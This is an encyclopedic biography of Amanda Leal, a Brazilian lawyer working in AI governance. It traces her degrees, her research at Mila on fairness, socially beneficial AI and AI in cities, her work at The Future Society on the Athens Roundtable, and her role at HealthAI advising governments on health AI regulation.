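# Amanda Leal: Career in AI Governance

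## From law in Brazil to AI policy

Amanda Leal is a Brazilian lawyer and political scientist who works in AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. She is AI Governance and Policy Specialist at HealthAI, a Geneva nonprofit, formerly called I-DAIR, that helps governments regulate AI in health. HealthAI's *Our Team* page still listed her in that role in December 2026, so The Future Society, which one university web page gives as her workplace, is a former employer. She is also the first author of *AI Governance in Health* (Leal, Kohan and Yap, 2025), a survey of the field published by HealthAI.

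Leal did research and managed projects at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montréal. *Missing Links in AI Governance* (Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi, 2023) puts the number of university researchers there at more than 1,000. She was also an associate in AI governance at The Future Society, a nonprofit that seeks "to align artificial intelligence through better governance", according to *Mai Lynn Miller Nguyen*, OECD.AI's profile of the nonprofit's head of communications. The Future Society runs the Athens Roundtable, a yearly international meeting on AI and the rule of law, which brought 140 people to London in December 2025, according to its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). Leal sits on the expert group on AI, data and privacy at OECD.AI, the AI policy site and expert network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental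 body that advises its member states on economic policy.

### The biographies and their limits

Nearly everything public about her studies and first jobs comes from three short biographies, hosted by HealthAI, OECD.AI (*Amanda Leal*) and the Canada Research Chair in Electoral Democracy (*Amanda Leal*). The Chair is a political science research group that meets at the Université de Montréal, and its *Activities News* page lists its seminars and a November 2024 conference there.

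People usually supply their own biographies, and the host publishes them with little change. Where these three agree, they probably repeat a single account, which is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. This is no reason to doubt them, since employers and former colleagues read such pages and could easily catch a false degree. The most common problem is outdated information, because nobody has to update a biography as soon as its subject changes jobs.

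HealthAI's own page lists one of Leal's colleagues, Anna Brezhneva, as Head of Fundraising & Partnerships, but the paragraph below that heading says she is "currently" Resource Mobilization Manager. She had the second title in early 2025, according to a staff slide in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Health*, a presentation by HealthAI's chief executive, Baptista Leite. Somebody seems to have updated the heading since then but not the paragraph. The lag is larger in Leal's case. The electoral democracy chair last updated her page on 26 August 2024, and the page still lists her at The Future Society.

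None of the biographies includes the year of either degree, the name of an employer in Brazil, or the start or end date of any post.

### Degrees and admission to the bar

Leal earned her law degree at the Universidade Federal do Rio Grande do Sul, a public university in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. Only the Canada Research Chair in Electoral Democracy names the university. OECD.AI calls the degree an LLB and adds that she completed her accreditation with the bar association in Brazil. Brazilian law graduates must pass the bar association's examination and enrol before they can practise, so by her own account, at least, Leal qualified as a practising lawyer before she turned to policy. Neither the chair nor HealthAI mentions the bar. HealthAI calls her an "internationally trained lawyer", which fits her Brazilian law degree and Canadian master's but could wrongly suggest that she studied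 law in several countries.

Leal's master's degree in political science is from the Université de Montréal, but her biographies name it differently. The chair's biography lists an "MA in political science (MAPI)", while OECD.AI's lists an MSc in Political Science. The two names may refer to different programmes. The Government of Québec's *Université de Montréal* page lists two master's programmes under political science, the *maîtrise en science politique* and the *maîtrise en affaires publiques et internationales* (public and international affairs). The initials MAPI match the second. TopUniversities' listing for prospective students, *Master in Political Science 12 months Postgraduate Programme By Université de Montréal*, describes the first as an MSc that provides training in research and political analysis.

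The two labels may refer to two programmes, and the more likely one is public and international affairs. "MAPI" is a specific local abbreviation that nobody would add by accident, and it comes from a research group at the university. Someone might well write "MSc in Political Science" for international readers who have never heard of the MAPI. Both labels could also be right, if the university awards a master of science for the public affairs programme. The difference matters little for her later work. All three biographies agree on a master's-level qualification in political science, which HealthAI shortens to "master of political science".

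### Legal work, then policy

Before Mila, Leal gave legal advice and did advocacy at public institutions and nonprofit organisations in Brazil, and handled legal advice and operations for education-technology companies in Latin America. OECD.AI lists these jobs in that order, before Mila and her research for the Global Observatory on Urban AI, a project on the use of AI in cities. The order looks chronological, but there are no years to confirm it. "Operations" suggests that she helped run the companies as well as advising on contracts and compliance, but no public description gives more detail.

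HealthAI gives the only figure for the length of her career, "over seven years" of experience across the public, private and nonprofit sectors, and lists communities, companies, governments, think tanks and multilateral organisations among those she has advised. The same biography mentions her place on a 2024 list of women in AI ethics, so it was written or revised in 2024 or later, and it was still online in December 2026. If the figure was right when written, and "over seven" means fewer than eight, she started working between 2016 and the end of 2019. She was researching the AI industry by 2021, which leaves roughly two to five years for the legal work in Brazil, the education-technology jobs and possibly part of the master's.

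Leal described this change in an interview with Claire Murigande, host of the podcast Narratives of Purpose, for the episode *On Bridging Theory and Practice in Health AI*. They spoke in Paris in June 2025, at a European digital health conference run by the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS). Leal said that she had a background in law from Brazil and came from "work in law and tech", and that she then "moved more into a policy career". She moved first into technology policy in general and then into AI governance. She said she joined HealthAI to bring what she had learned in international policy discussions into health, and to learn from the health sector.

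Leal did not say why or when she moved from legal practice to policy. Judging by the order of events, the likely turning points were her education-technology work, which is the first job in her biographies that combines law with technology, and her degree in Montréal.

Her listed research interests fit the same path. OECD.AI lists policies and regulation against disinformation, digital and information literacy, the responsible adoption of AI in the public sector, and the difficulties of applying ethics in the AI industry. The Canada Research Chair in Electoral Democracy emphasises democracy and technology, including the influence of social media and emerging technologies on elections. HealthAI says she specialises in law and technology, public policy and "socio-technical" AI research, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it. Each list was evidently adapted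 to its host's readers, which will explain some of the differences. Still, most of the topics are ones a lawyer or political scientist would choose, and few require training in computer science. None of the lists includes health, not even HealthAI's, so it seems to have entered her work when she took the job there.

### Two forms of one name

Leal's work from her Mila years appears under two names. *Missing Links in AI Governance*, a book Mila produced with UNESCO, credits her as Amanda Leal de Lima Alves, for coordination and as co-author of two chapters. The Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy, included a workshop on the book, and the forum's *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2022) page lists "Amanda Leal, Mila" as an organiser and as online moderator.

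Her HealthAI biography, under the short name, connects the two. It lists *Missing Links in AI Governance* and "AI and Cities" among her co-authored works. The latter is *AI & Cities* (2022), a report that UN-Habitat, the United Nations programme for towns and cities, prepared with Mila. The electoral democracy chair credits her with the same two works. A biography is the subject's own claim, but the workshop also supports the match. Benjamin Prud'homme, who organised it with "Amanda Leal", was one of the book's editors. Golnoosh Farnadi, who spoke at the workshop, was another editor and had written one of the two chapters with "Amanda Leal de Lima Alves". It would be a remarkable coincidence if two people with such similar names had worked at the same institute on the same project.

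A catalogue that files authors by their last surname will list the chapters under Alves, so a search for "Amanda Leal" alone can miss them. Her later work at HealthAI uses the short form of her name.

### Dates

Some of the dates below show where she was at a given time, while others show only the earliest or latest she could have arrived or left.

| Date | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
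| 2021 | Leal's recollection, on Narratives of Purpose, of research on the gender gap in the AI industry | Year of the research, from memory; no employer named |
| 2022 | Workshop page of the Internet Governance Forum | Firm: at Mila |
| 20 March 2023 | Launch of *Missing Links in AI Governance*, announced by Mila (2023) | Firm for the book; loose for her post at Mila |
| 26 October 2023 | Her article on the Athens Roundtable, on OECD.AI | Firm for the article; suggests that she had joined The Future Society |
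| 26 August 2024 | Profile at the Canada Research Chair in Electoral Democracy | Bound: probably still at The Future Society |
| 21 February 2025 | Staff slide of Baptista Leite | Bound: at HealthAI by this date |
| June 2025 | Interview in Paris on Narratives of Purpose | Firm: at HealthAI |
| December 2025 | Title page of the report by Leal and colleagues | Firm: at HealthAI |
| December 2026 | Team page of HealthAI | Firm: still on the staff list |

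Her departure from Mila is the less certain of the two moves. The March 2023 book lists her Mila titles, but authors often supply these details long before publication, and the book grew out of a 2021 call for contributions, so she may have left by the time it launched. The October 2023 article is about an event that The Future Society organises, so she had probably joined by then, though an outside contributor could have written it. The best estimate is that she changed employers sometime between 2022 and October 2023.

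The two bounds on her move to HealthAI, August 2024 and February 2025, are just under six months apart, and the later one is better supported. The August date is the update stamp for the whole page. Whoever edited it that day may have corrected something else without checking her job title, so she could have left The Future Society earlier. The February date comes from the file name of the chief executive's presentation, where a slide lists her among seventeen people, two of them external consultants, with the title she has kept since. She cannot have joined later than that unless HealthAI put her on the slide before her first day.

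HealthAI has since revised its staff list. The team page includes Russell Pearson, Head of Regulatory Innovation & Policy, who was not on the slide, so Leal's entry on the page in December 2026 is unlikely to be left over from early 2025.

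## Research and publications at Mila

Leal's best-documented job at Mila was coordinating the book *Missing Links in AI Governance*. Mila and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, selected its 18 contributions from the replies to their worldwide call. The subjects range from third-party audits to Indigenous rights, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. Prud'homme and colleagues name no other coordinator and thank Leal for the "tireless coordination work" that made the book possible, but they do not list her duties. Much of the work was probably keeping 18 sets of authors, two publishers, and outside translators and designers on schedule.

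The Quebec government paid part of the cost. At the launch in March 2023, contributor Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder and scientific director, discussed the promise and pitfalls of AI with fellow contributor Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental effects (Mila, 2023).

An editor of the book co-wrote each of Leal's two chapters, so their selection is weaker evidence of outside approval than the selection of an outsider's chapter would be. Both chapters make policy arguments rather than report experiments. Like the report on AI in cities that she worked on in the same period, they discuss how people outside a technology company can influence what it builds.

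### Fairness in the AI industry

Leal wrote "The AI industry through the lens of ethics and fairness" with Golnoosh Farnadi, an assistant professor at the business school HEC Montréal, and Rebecca Salganik, a master's student. Leal was a research assistant in Farnadi's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. According to a footnote, they wrote the chapter shortly before UNESCO launched its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, so the text was more than a year old when the book came out.

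Farnadi, Leal and Salganik begin by pointing out that the law can hold a person responsible for discrimination, but the designers of a model that discriminates do not face the same consequences. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that tries to stop machine learning models from discriminating, had developed methods that companies rarely used. To find out why, the three interviewed seven researchers, in writing or by video, and arranged the highlights by theme. The seven included Margaret Mitchell, who had founded Google's ethical AI group; Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's team on algorithmic harms; and Vidushi Marda, a lawyer at the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19. The interviewees were well informed but not representative. All of them shared the interviewers' commitment to ethics in AI, so none was likely to defend the industry's habits, and seven people are too few to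 show how common a practice is.

The main case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used in bail hearings to predict whether a defendant would commit another offence. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that the tool was almost twice as likely to label Black defendants high risk, compared with white defendants, when they did not go on to reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased by its own mathematical definition of fairness, and auditors confirmed that it met that definition. An invented example shows how a tool can pass one test and fail another:

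| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool labels high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Share of those labelled high risk who reoffend | 35 of 50 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Share of those who do not reoffend but get the high-risk label | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one. ProPublica complained about the kind of error in the last row. Farnadi and her co-authors write that researchers had identified 21 definitions of fairness by 2018, almost all of them "completely incompatible". This claim is too strong, because the conflict in the example comes from the groups' different rates of reoffending. If the rates were equal, one tool could satisfy both tests.

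Companies often avoid the choice by not testing for fairness. Mitchell said developers try to raise a standard overall score, when they should break the results down by context and start from who is most likely to be harmed. Without such tests, the burden falls on the person affected. Chowdhury pointed out that someone who suspects discrimination has to prove the system is biased, which is nearly impossible for anyone who is not a data scientist.

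The interviewees also blamed the make-up of the companies' staff. Chowdhury described engineers who treat ethics as another team's job, although the people who built a model know it best and the ethics team lacks the staff to repair it. Mitchell said that companies hire people from underrepresented groups mostly into junior posts, where they have little say, and then struggle to keep them. The evidence is testimony, and the authors do not overstate it. They accept that hiring women cannot ensure that an algorithm treats women fairly. A diverse team may notice more problems, but it still needs tests and a manager willing to act on the results.

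Companies' published principles also have little effect if nobody enforces them. Ulrich Aïvodji, a computer scientist at ÉTS Montréal, warned of "ethics washing", in which a company gives a false impression of following guidelines. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, however, cautioned that strict requirements can shut out start-ups, and that in a long supply chain it is hard to trace an accident to the company responsible.

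Farnadi and colleagues propose widening participation in making the rules, educating the public about AI, and giving people more control over their own data. Their interviewees disagreed about the rules. Joanna Shields, a former British minister who ran the drug discovery company BenevolentAI, wanted an intergovernmental body that could impose consequences for misuse. Chowdhury doubted that one set of laws could respect different ideas of fairness, and said that people could not yet agree on what an audit looks like. Farnadi and colleagues conclude that governments, auditors, subject experts and the public should share responsibility. This is in tension with their opening complaint that nobody is liable, because each party can leave a shared responsibility to the others.

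Mitchell's proposal is the most concrete in the chapter. A regulator sets broad goals, the company chooses suitable measures and presents its results, and an independent auditor follows up problems that researchers report. For COMPAS, the regulator might require that risk scores treat racial groups fairly. Northpointe would then submit the measure on which its tool did well, much as it did in 2016. The scheme therefore needs either a regulator that names the measures in advance or an auditor with enough data to calculate others. A court would then see both of the last two rows of the table and have to decide which mattered more for bail.

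### AI that markets neglect

"Innovation ecosystems for socially beneficial AI" lists Leal as a researcher on Mila's AI for Humanity team. She wrote the chapter with Bengio; Benjamin Prud'homme, who directed the team; Allison Cohen, who managed applied projects there; and Noah Oder, a master's student at McGill University and Sciences Po Paris. Prud'homme later became Mila's vice-president of policy, safety and global affairs, according to his profile on the Singapore Conference on AI website.

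Bengio and colleagues worry more about useful AI going unbuilt than about harmful AI. They argue that governments either fund the industry in general or restrict its worst applications, and that neither policy leads companies to work on unprofitable problems. Under the definition of "AI for social good" they borrow, a project must address a problem that harms people or nature, or enable a socially preferable or sustainable development, without creating new harms or widening inequalities.

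Some of their examples of what the market produces are better than others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within 24 hours of its launch in 2016. A tool for detecting skin cancer worked well on light skin and poorly on dark skin. This example fits the argument, since they trace the failure to a skew in data, resources and market incentives. They also cite a system that infers sexual orientation from photographs, but it came from two academic researchers, so it is poor evidence of what the profit motive does.

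Their main case, antibiotic resistance, is much stronger. Resistant infections played a part in 4.95 million deaths in 2019 and directly caused 1.27 million of them. New drugs would be enormously valuable, but a company has to recover its costs through sales, and several things keep those sales low:

- At first only a small share of infected patients carry a resistant strain.
- Doctors rightly keep a new antibiotic in reserve, so that bacteria do not adapt to it.
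- Antibiotics sell for much less than other kinds of drug.
- A drug that stops a resistant strain early also prevents the infections that would have created demand for it.

By the time a strain is common enough to make a drug profitable, many people have died, and developing the drug can take another decade.

The paper compares this with the tragedy of the commons, which the economist William Forster Lloyd described in 1833. Each farmer gains by grazing more cattle on shared land, but together they ruin it. The comparison fits existing antibiotics, because every prescription slightly reduces their effectiveness for everyone. It fits new antibiotics less well, because too few people pay for them even though they would benefit everybody. The remedy there is to pay for more of them rather than limit their use.

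AI could search far more candidate molecules than laboratories can test, which could help a process that usually takes about ten years and costs billions of dollars. The chapter identifies three obstacles: companies keep their data private, start-ups and poorer countries lack expertise, and university laboratories are small and let each researcher choose a topic, which suits exploration better than a shared mission.

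The chapter makes seven recommendations. Governments should train people in both AI and its social effects, carry research through to industrial use, build centres of excellence, fund every stage of development, support start-ups with social aims, pay for research that has great social but little commercial value, and promote data sharing that protects privacy. The sixth addresses the problem most directly. Existing subsidies often cover only part of a company's research costs, so a company will apply only if it expects to profit from the share it pays itself. The authors want governments to identify neglected fields with the help of centres of excellence, whose experts would also evaluate grant applications. The chapter uses Mila as an example of such a centre, and four of the five authors worked there. The advice may still be right, but a government that followed it would need rules to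 stop experts from judging their colleagues' applications.

Most of the recommendations would make discovery cheaper or faster, which only partly solves the antibiotic problem. A cheap new drug still sells badly if doctors keep it in reserve. Paying developers regardless of how many doses they sell would address this more directly. Bengio and colleagues mention in a footnote that Sweden, Germany and the United States were testing new reimbursement models for antibiotics, but they should have included such models in the recommendations.

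Under the data-sharing proposal, a government that invites AI companies to bid for a project can require the winner to publish every dataset the project generates. Suppose a health ministry pays a company to test 50,000 molecules against resistant bacteria. The company publishes all the results, including the failures, and a university or a rival can train its own model on them without repeating the tests. The authors acknowledge that the company will ask for a higher price because it loses exclusive use of the data, but they expect the long-term benefits to outweigh this. The condition would not cover data that drug companies already hold, which is one of the obstacles the chapter describes. Hospital records of resistant infections, unlike test results on molecules, contain personal information, and the chapter does not explain how a ministry could require their open publication and still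 protect patients.

The authors admit that politicians find long-term benefits hard to promote, and that without measurement nobody can tell whether public money has had an effect. They suggest judging the results by their economic, social and environmental benefits, but do not choose a measure for any of these.

### Managing AI risk in cities

City governments want useful AI systems, usually have to buy them, and must answer for the harm they cause. UN-Habitat and Mila wrote their 124-page report, *AI & Cities*, to help local authorities decide whether to use AI and where it is appropriate. According to a French-language Mila press release, Mila presented the report at a panel of the fourth Urban Economy Forum, which opened on 3 October 2022.

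Leal is one of eleven authors listed below six lead authors. Her name comes first among the eleven because they are listed alphabetically by first name. Farnadi is a lead author, as is Catherine Régis, another editor of *Missing Links in AI Governance*. Salganik is among the eleven and Prud'homme co-led Mila's core team, so Leal worked with much the same group on the book and the report. The credits do not identify who wrote each part, and nothing confirms that Leal, a lawyer, wrote the passages on regulation and accountability.

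The report describes uses of AI in energy, transport, public safety, water and waste, healthcare, urban planning and city administration. Its more original part is a method for managing risk across the life of a system, which it divides into five phases. Each risk has a definition, examples, links to related risks and a list of questions for officials. A landslide warning system, which appears in several of the report's examples, shows how the method would work:

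1. **Framing.** Officials ask whether AI is the best tool, whether the law permits it, who is accountable and whether local staff can run it. They also check that the city can afford upkeep, because lives would depend on predictions that become less accurate as a neglected system deteriorates. And they set limits on other uses. The report warns of "mission creep" and gives the example of a satellite system for forecasting weather and preventing landslides that also served to map poor communities for forced evictions.
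2. **Design.** The developers choose the data, the type of algorithm and the outputs. The people living on the slopes should have a say here, since designers build their own assumptions into the system.
3. **Implementation.** Engineers train and test the algorithm. If the old records leave out informal settlements, its warnings may be least reliable where houses are weakest.
4. **Deployment.** The system leaves the laboratory, and the city has to protect it from attack and persuade residents to trust it without trusting it blindly.
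5. **Maintenance.** An earthquake may change the terrain so much that the original data no longer describe it, a problem known as data drift. The city then has to retrain the system or retire it.

The phases form a cycle, and a fault that appears during maintenance can send a system back to design. The report also distinguishes data drift from concept drift, in which the meaning of what a system predicts changes, as when people revise their idea of what counts as spam. But it illustrates concept drift with air-quality forecasts that failed during COVID-19 lockdowns. The air had changed, so this looks more like data drift by the report's definitions.

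A bigger difficulty is that most cities will miss the early phases. UN-Habitat and Mila expect cities to buy the vast majority of their AI, and note that many will first deal with a system when they deploy it. By then the vendor has chosen the data and the design, and may refuse to disclose them. The report describes American police departments that bought facial recognition systems without understanding the design and fed them forensic sketches, which produced inaccurate and discriminatory results.

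A city can put the early questions into the purchase contract. One of the report's 20 recommendations for a city's AI strategy is to adapt procurement, with Amsterdam as the model. Amsterdam's standard clauses cover technical transparency, procedural transparency and the ability to explain a system's results. A city buying the landslide system could require the vendor to disclose where the training data came from, allow outside tests and supply updates after an earthquake. The report also recommends public registers of the algorithms a city uses, and monitoring on a cycle of one, three and six years.

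Even so, the method relies heavily on the judgement of the officials who use it, because it provides questions but no scores. In the report, UN-Habitat and Mila call limited capacity one of the biggest challenges for cities, rich and poor alike. A small town may be able to ask a vendor how it tested an algorithm but not to judge the answer. In their conclusion, the two organisations admit that there is no standard recipe and call for more work on non-Western cities, on practical urban planning and on ways to include residents. The first gap shows in the strategy chapter, where the main case studies come from London, Amsterdam and Barcelona.

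The law has changed since these works appeared, and the European Union's AI Act now classes some common urban uses of AI as high-risk or limited-risk, according to CIDOB (2024), a research centre on international affairs in Barcelona. In Europe, at least, companies no longer set all the standards for such systems themselves, a practice that was one of Farnadi, Leal and Salganik's main worries.

### The Global Observatory on Urban AI

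CIDOB also leads the Global Observatory on Urban AI with the cities of Barcelona, London and Amsterdam. It aims to help cities use AI effectively and ethically, according to Wray's (2021) report on the launch, *Cities launch ‘observatory’ for ethical AI*. Its main product, a public atlas of city projects, opened with 106 initiatives in 36 cities, according to Wray's (2022) *Atlas maps how cities around the world are using AI*. By June 2024, CIDOB counted more than 200 initiatives from 70 cities.

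Leal's OECD.AI profile, *Amanda Leal*, does not describe her research for the Observatory. She may have worked on the atlas, but no public source connects her with it. The Observatory's website has an entry on the cities report by UN-Habitat and Mila. Shazade Jameson, one of the report's six lead authors, also did policy research for the Observatory with CIDOB, according to CIDOB's author biographies (2025).

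## The Future Society, HealthAI and her stated views

After Mila, Leal became an associate in AI governance at The Future Society. Her OECD.AI profile, *Amanda Leal*, lists one publication, "Bridging the gap in AI governance and the rule of law", a short article of 26 October 2023 about that year's Athens Roundtable. The article is also on OECD's *Niki Iliadis*, the profile of The Future Society's director of AI and the rule of law, so the two evidently wrote it together, perhaps with others. Iliadis was responsible for the Roundtable and would be unlikely to co-write its announcement with an outsider, so Leal was very probably on the staff by then.

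### The 2023 Athens Roundtable

The article, subtitled "How will AI developments impact political, judicial, and legislative action?", came out five weeks before the meeting. Under the rule of law, governments and companies answer to public laws that independent courts apply. AI strains this when an agency relies on a system that nobody can explain well enough to challenge in court, or when companies release products faster than legislatures can write laws for them. The subject was close to how Leal saw her work. Her OECD.AI biography describes a career focused on "bridging the gap between emerging technologies and the rule of law".

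The Future Society's press release *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023) justified the meeting mainly by its timing. That year Congress held many hearings on AI, leading companies made voluntary commitments, and the Biden administration issued an executive order. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, China introduced rules for generative AI, and the European Union was in the last stage of negotiating its AI Act. The nonprofit wanted to use these openings to reduce the risks of generative AI and foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. The agenda also included the growing power of big technology companies and shifts in geopolitics, according to *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), the event page of IISTP, a co-host at George Washington University.

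The discussions are very unlikely to have changed the text of the EU's AI Act, because European negotiators reached a political agreement on it about a week after the meeting. The timing was better for influencing US legislation, since Congress was still choosing between very different kinds of law.

The Roundtable met at George Washington University on 30 November and 1 December 2023, opening on the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Five members of Congress were among the speakers, according to GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023). Senator Brian Schatz had introduced legislation to label AI-generated content and have a federal commission develop a regulatory structure for AI, much as an earlier law did for radio and television. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working with colleagues from both parties to ban deceptive AI content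 meant to influence federal elections. Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled that Congress had failed to protect privacy or limit the power of social media companies.

A ban on one use of AI is easier to write than a charter for a commission, but legislators would need another law for each new harm. A commission could adjust its rules as the technology changed, if Congress gave it the staff and powers to do so.

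Klobuchar's subject is closest to Leal's research interests, which include disinformation and the effect of new technologies on elections. The announced speakers also included two people Leal knew from her work at Mila: Yoshua Bengio, her co-author on the innovation chapter, and Rumman Chowdhury, who was interviewed for the chapter on the AI industry. Neither GW Today nor the press release names Leal, and it is not known whether she took part in the meeting or in what role.

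### Other work at The Future Society

The nonprofit drew eight recommendations on foundation models and generative AI from the Washington discussions, according to The Future Society's *Niki Iliadis*. It also commented on the G7's draft code of conduct for AI developers, sent feedback on a draft UN General Assembly resolution, and gathered the views of 84 experts ahead of France's 2025 AI summit. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* lists all three projects, and at least some of them took place during Leal's time there. No public record documents her role in this work or in any work on the EU AI Act.

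That is weak evidence about how much she did, because the nonprofit often publishes under its own name. One example is its chapter in WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI* (2024), a collection from an international engineering federation. The chapter proposes ten principles for designing institutions to govern AI. The Future Society's website credits the chapter to "TFS members" without naming them, and Leal could be one.

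### An expert group and an award

Leal was a member of OECD.AI's expert group on AI, data and privacy by August 2024, according to the electoral democracy chair's *Amanda Leal*, and HealthAI's staff page also lists her as a member. She seems to have kept the seat when she changed employers, which suggests that she joined for her own expertise rather than as a delegate of The Future Society. Her OECD.AI profile doesn't mention the group, and no public source describes her contributions to it.

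HealthAI also lists her among the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" for 2024. The year suggests that the honour was for her earlier work rather than work in health. When Claire Murigande asked about it on Narratives of Purpose, Leal said she was grateful, and that her own research on the gender gap had taught her how important it is to draw attention to women's achievements. The list put her in touch with other women in the field. She was "pretty sure" that it had also brought her opportunities, since people in AI governance build careers on reputation, but she gave no example. The award's effect would be hard to separate from that of the publications and posts that presumably earned it.

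### How HealthAI works with governments

The June interview in Paris must have taken place in 2025. Murigande gives no year, but Leal had not yet joined HealthAI in June 2024, and the episode was online by May 2026. Leal was about to speak on a panel called "It Starts with Data: Closing the Gap" in the HIMSS conference's women's health track.

According to Leal, HealthAI begins its work with a country by reviewing, together with the government, the laws that apply to health and technology and the institutions that enforce them. Other ministries usually have a claim to oversee medical AI alongside the health ministry, she said, and a country may have separate strategies for AI and digital health. HealthAI looks at how these fit together and proposes changes. It then trains public servants and policymakers, and supplies tools that follow international standards but take account of local conditions.

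Suppose a country's hospitals want to buy software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The health ministry licenses medical devices under a law written with X-ray machines in mind. Another ministry runs the national AI strategy, and a data protection authority decides who may use the scans. Each could easily assume one of the others has checked whether the software works on local patients. A review would expose the gap, and HealthAI might propose that the device regulator do the checking. The regulator's staff would then need to learn to read a study of the software's accuracy, and a checklist based on international guidance would help them ask every vendor the same questions.

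HealthAI also runs what it calls a community of practice, in which people from different countries and sectors discuss problems in AI governance and compare solutions. Leal presents this as HealthAI practising the inclusive governance it recommends. A regulator facing the tuberculosis software for the first time could also use the community to ask another regulator that has already dealt with something similar.

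According to HealthAI, several of Leal's colleagues have clearly defined roles in this work. Peiling Yap, the chief scientist and Leal's co-author on the 2025 survey of the field, develops the training and leads the community of practice. Paul Campbell and Russell Pearson, who handle regulation, both came from the British medicines and devices regulator. Leal's entry describes her expertise but not her duties. The survey is the best evidence of what she does there, and it suggests that a good part of her job is research and policy analysis.

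HealthAI can only advise the governments that choose to partner with it, so a ministry that would lose authority under a proposed change can ignore the proposal. In the interview, Leal explained the method but named no partner country and no law that had changed as a result of the work, so her account doesn't show how well the method works.

### International standards and local conditions

Leal described HealthAI as a bridge between international organisations and national governments, and said its tools have to fit "the realities on the ground". The case for this is strong in health. An international standard may require a hospital to monitor an AI system's accuracy continuously, which is reasonable where the hospital has engineers and electronic records. In a clinic with paper files, the rule would either keep out a useful tool or go unenforced, and a yearly check on a sample of patients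 might protect people better.

But if 30 countries each adapt a standard differently, a company has to meet 30 sets of requirements and may skip the smaller markets. Governments could limit this problem by agreeing on what a developer has to prove and varying only how a hospital monitors the product afterwards. Leal did not discuss this trade-off. Pearson's entry on HealthAI's staff page mentions aligning the systems of richer and poorer countries, so the organisation evidently also cares about consistency.

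She connected her outlook with Brazil, where, she said, people believe in community, social justice and a central role for civil society in policy. She also mentioned that the country has a reputation for diplomacy and was present when the United Nations was created. Her description is generous, given how much political conflict Brazil has, and it is better evidence of her own values than of what Brazilians in general believe. Those values fit her choice of employers, since The Future Society and HealthAI both try to get governments and other groups to agree on rules.

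### Accountability

Leal told Murigande that she wanted a "positive agenda" for AI governance, to steer the technology towards responsible development and use. The more she learned about health and other sectors, the more she thought that "it all comes down to accountability", an idea she believes people can apply in many settings. She did not define the term in the interview. In AI policy it usually means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain what a system did and face consequences if it caused harm.

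It is difficult to assign responsibility for errors in medical software. If a program misses a tumour, the radiologist can blame the program, the hospital can point to the regulator's approval, and the company can reply that the hospital used it on the wrong kind of patient. A government can settle much of this in advance, for example by making the company responsible for the accuracy it advertised, the hospital for choosing suitable patients, and the radiologist for the final reading. Leal was concerned with this question before she worked in health. Her earlier chapter with Farnadi and Salganik opens with the complaint that the designers of discriminatory models escape the consequences.

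Still, "all" is too strong, because somebody has to notice a harm before anyone can answer for it. A hospital that never compares the program's readings with later diagnoses will not find the tumours the program missed. A regulator may also know which company is responsible but have no staff who can test the company's defence. HealthAI spends much of its effort on training for this reason, and Leal's job is a good argument that accountability needs expertise.

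### Health as a model for other sectors

Leal called health "the most consequential domain for society, for AI governance", and said solutions found there could transfer to other sectors. Her other reasons for starting with health were that it is already heavily regulated, with long experience of trying to make products safe, and that AI could do a great deal of good there, for example in diagnosis and sharing knowledge.

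Incident reporting is probably the best example in her favour. Doctors and manufacturers have reported the side effects of drugs and the faults of medical devices for decades, and regulators use the reports to issue warnings or withdraw products. The Future Society now wants a similar system for AI in general, with common reporting frameworks, secure sharing of information and early warning systems across borders. People designing such a system could learn a lot from the health sector, including how to persuade busy professionals to file reports.

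Product approval is harder to transfer. A medical regulator normally judges a device for a stated purpose, and the manufacturer can compare its results with what later happened to patients. A general-purpose chatbot may help one person with homework and another with a legal dispute, so there is no single purpose to test. The Washington meeting that Leal helped announce was about such general-purpose models. Many sectors also lack an established regulator that could adopt the methods. Schatz looked to a federal commission partly because no existing agency had the job, and Blumenthal complained that Congress had never acted on social media.

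In its response to an American government consultation on AI accountability, The Future Society instead favoured a "horizontal" approach, in which the same basic rules apply across sectors. This is compatible with starting with health, since a general law can set minimum duties and a health regulator can add to them. But a country with few specialists has to choose where to start, and Leal's argument for health is then persuasive, because health often already has a regulator, inspectors and a habit of demanding evidence.

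Her claim about consequences is more debatable. The Future Society's list of severe risks includes offensive cyber capabilities, mass manipulation, autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. A health ministry can do little about most of these. Health may well be where AI most often affects whether an ordinary person lives or dies, but a rare disaster elsewhere could kill more people, and experience approving diagnostic software would do little to help prevent it.

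Health regulators also learn from other sectors. Campbell led work on the AI Airlock at the British regulator, and Pearson is a former head of it. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator had opened a sandbox for financial technology firms in 2016, years before the Airlock. This supports Leal's belief that methods can move between sectors, but weakens the case that health is the natural place to invent them.

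### Women in AI and gaps in data

When asked how wide the gender gap in AI was, Leal cited figures from memory from her 2021 research, which was then four years old. She thought women made up at most about 30% of computer science students in many countries. She added that the gap continues into leadership positions and that most venture capital goes to start-ups led by men.

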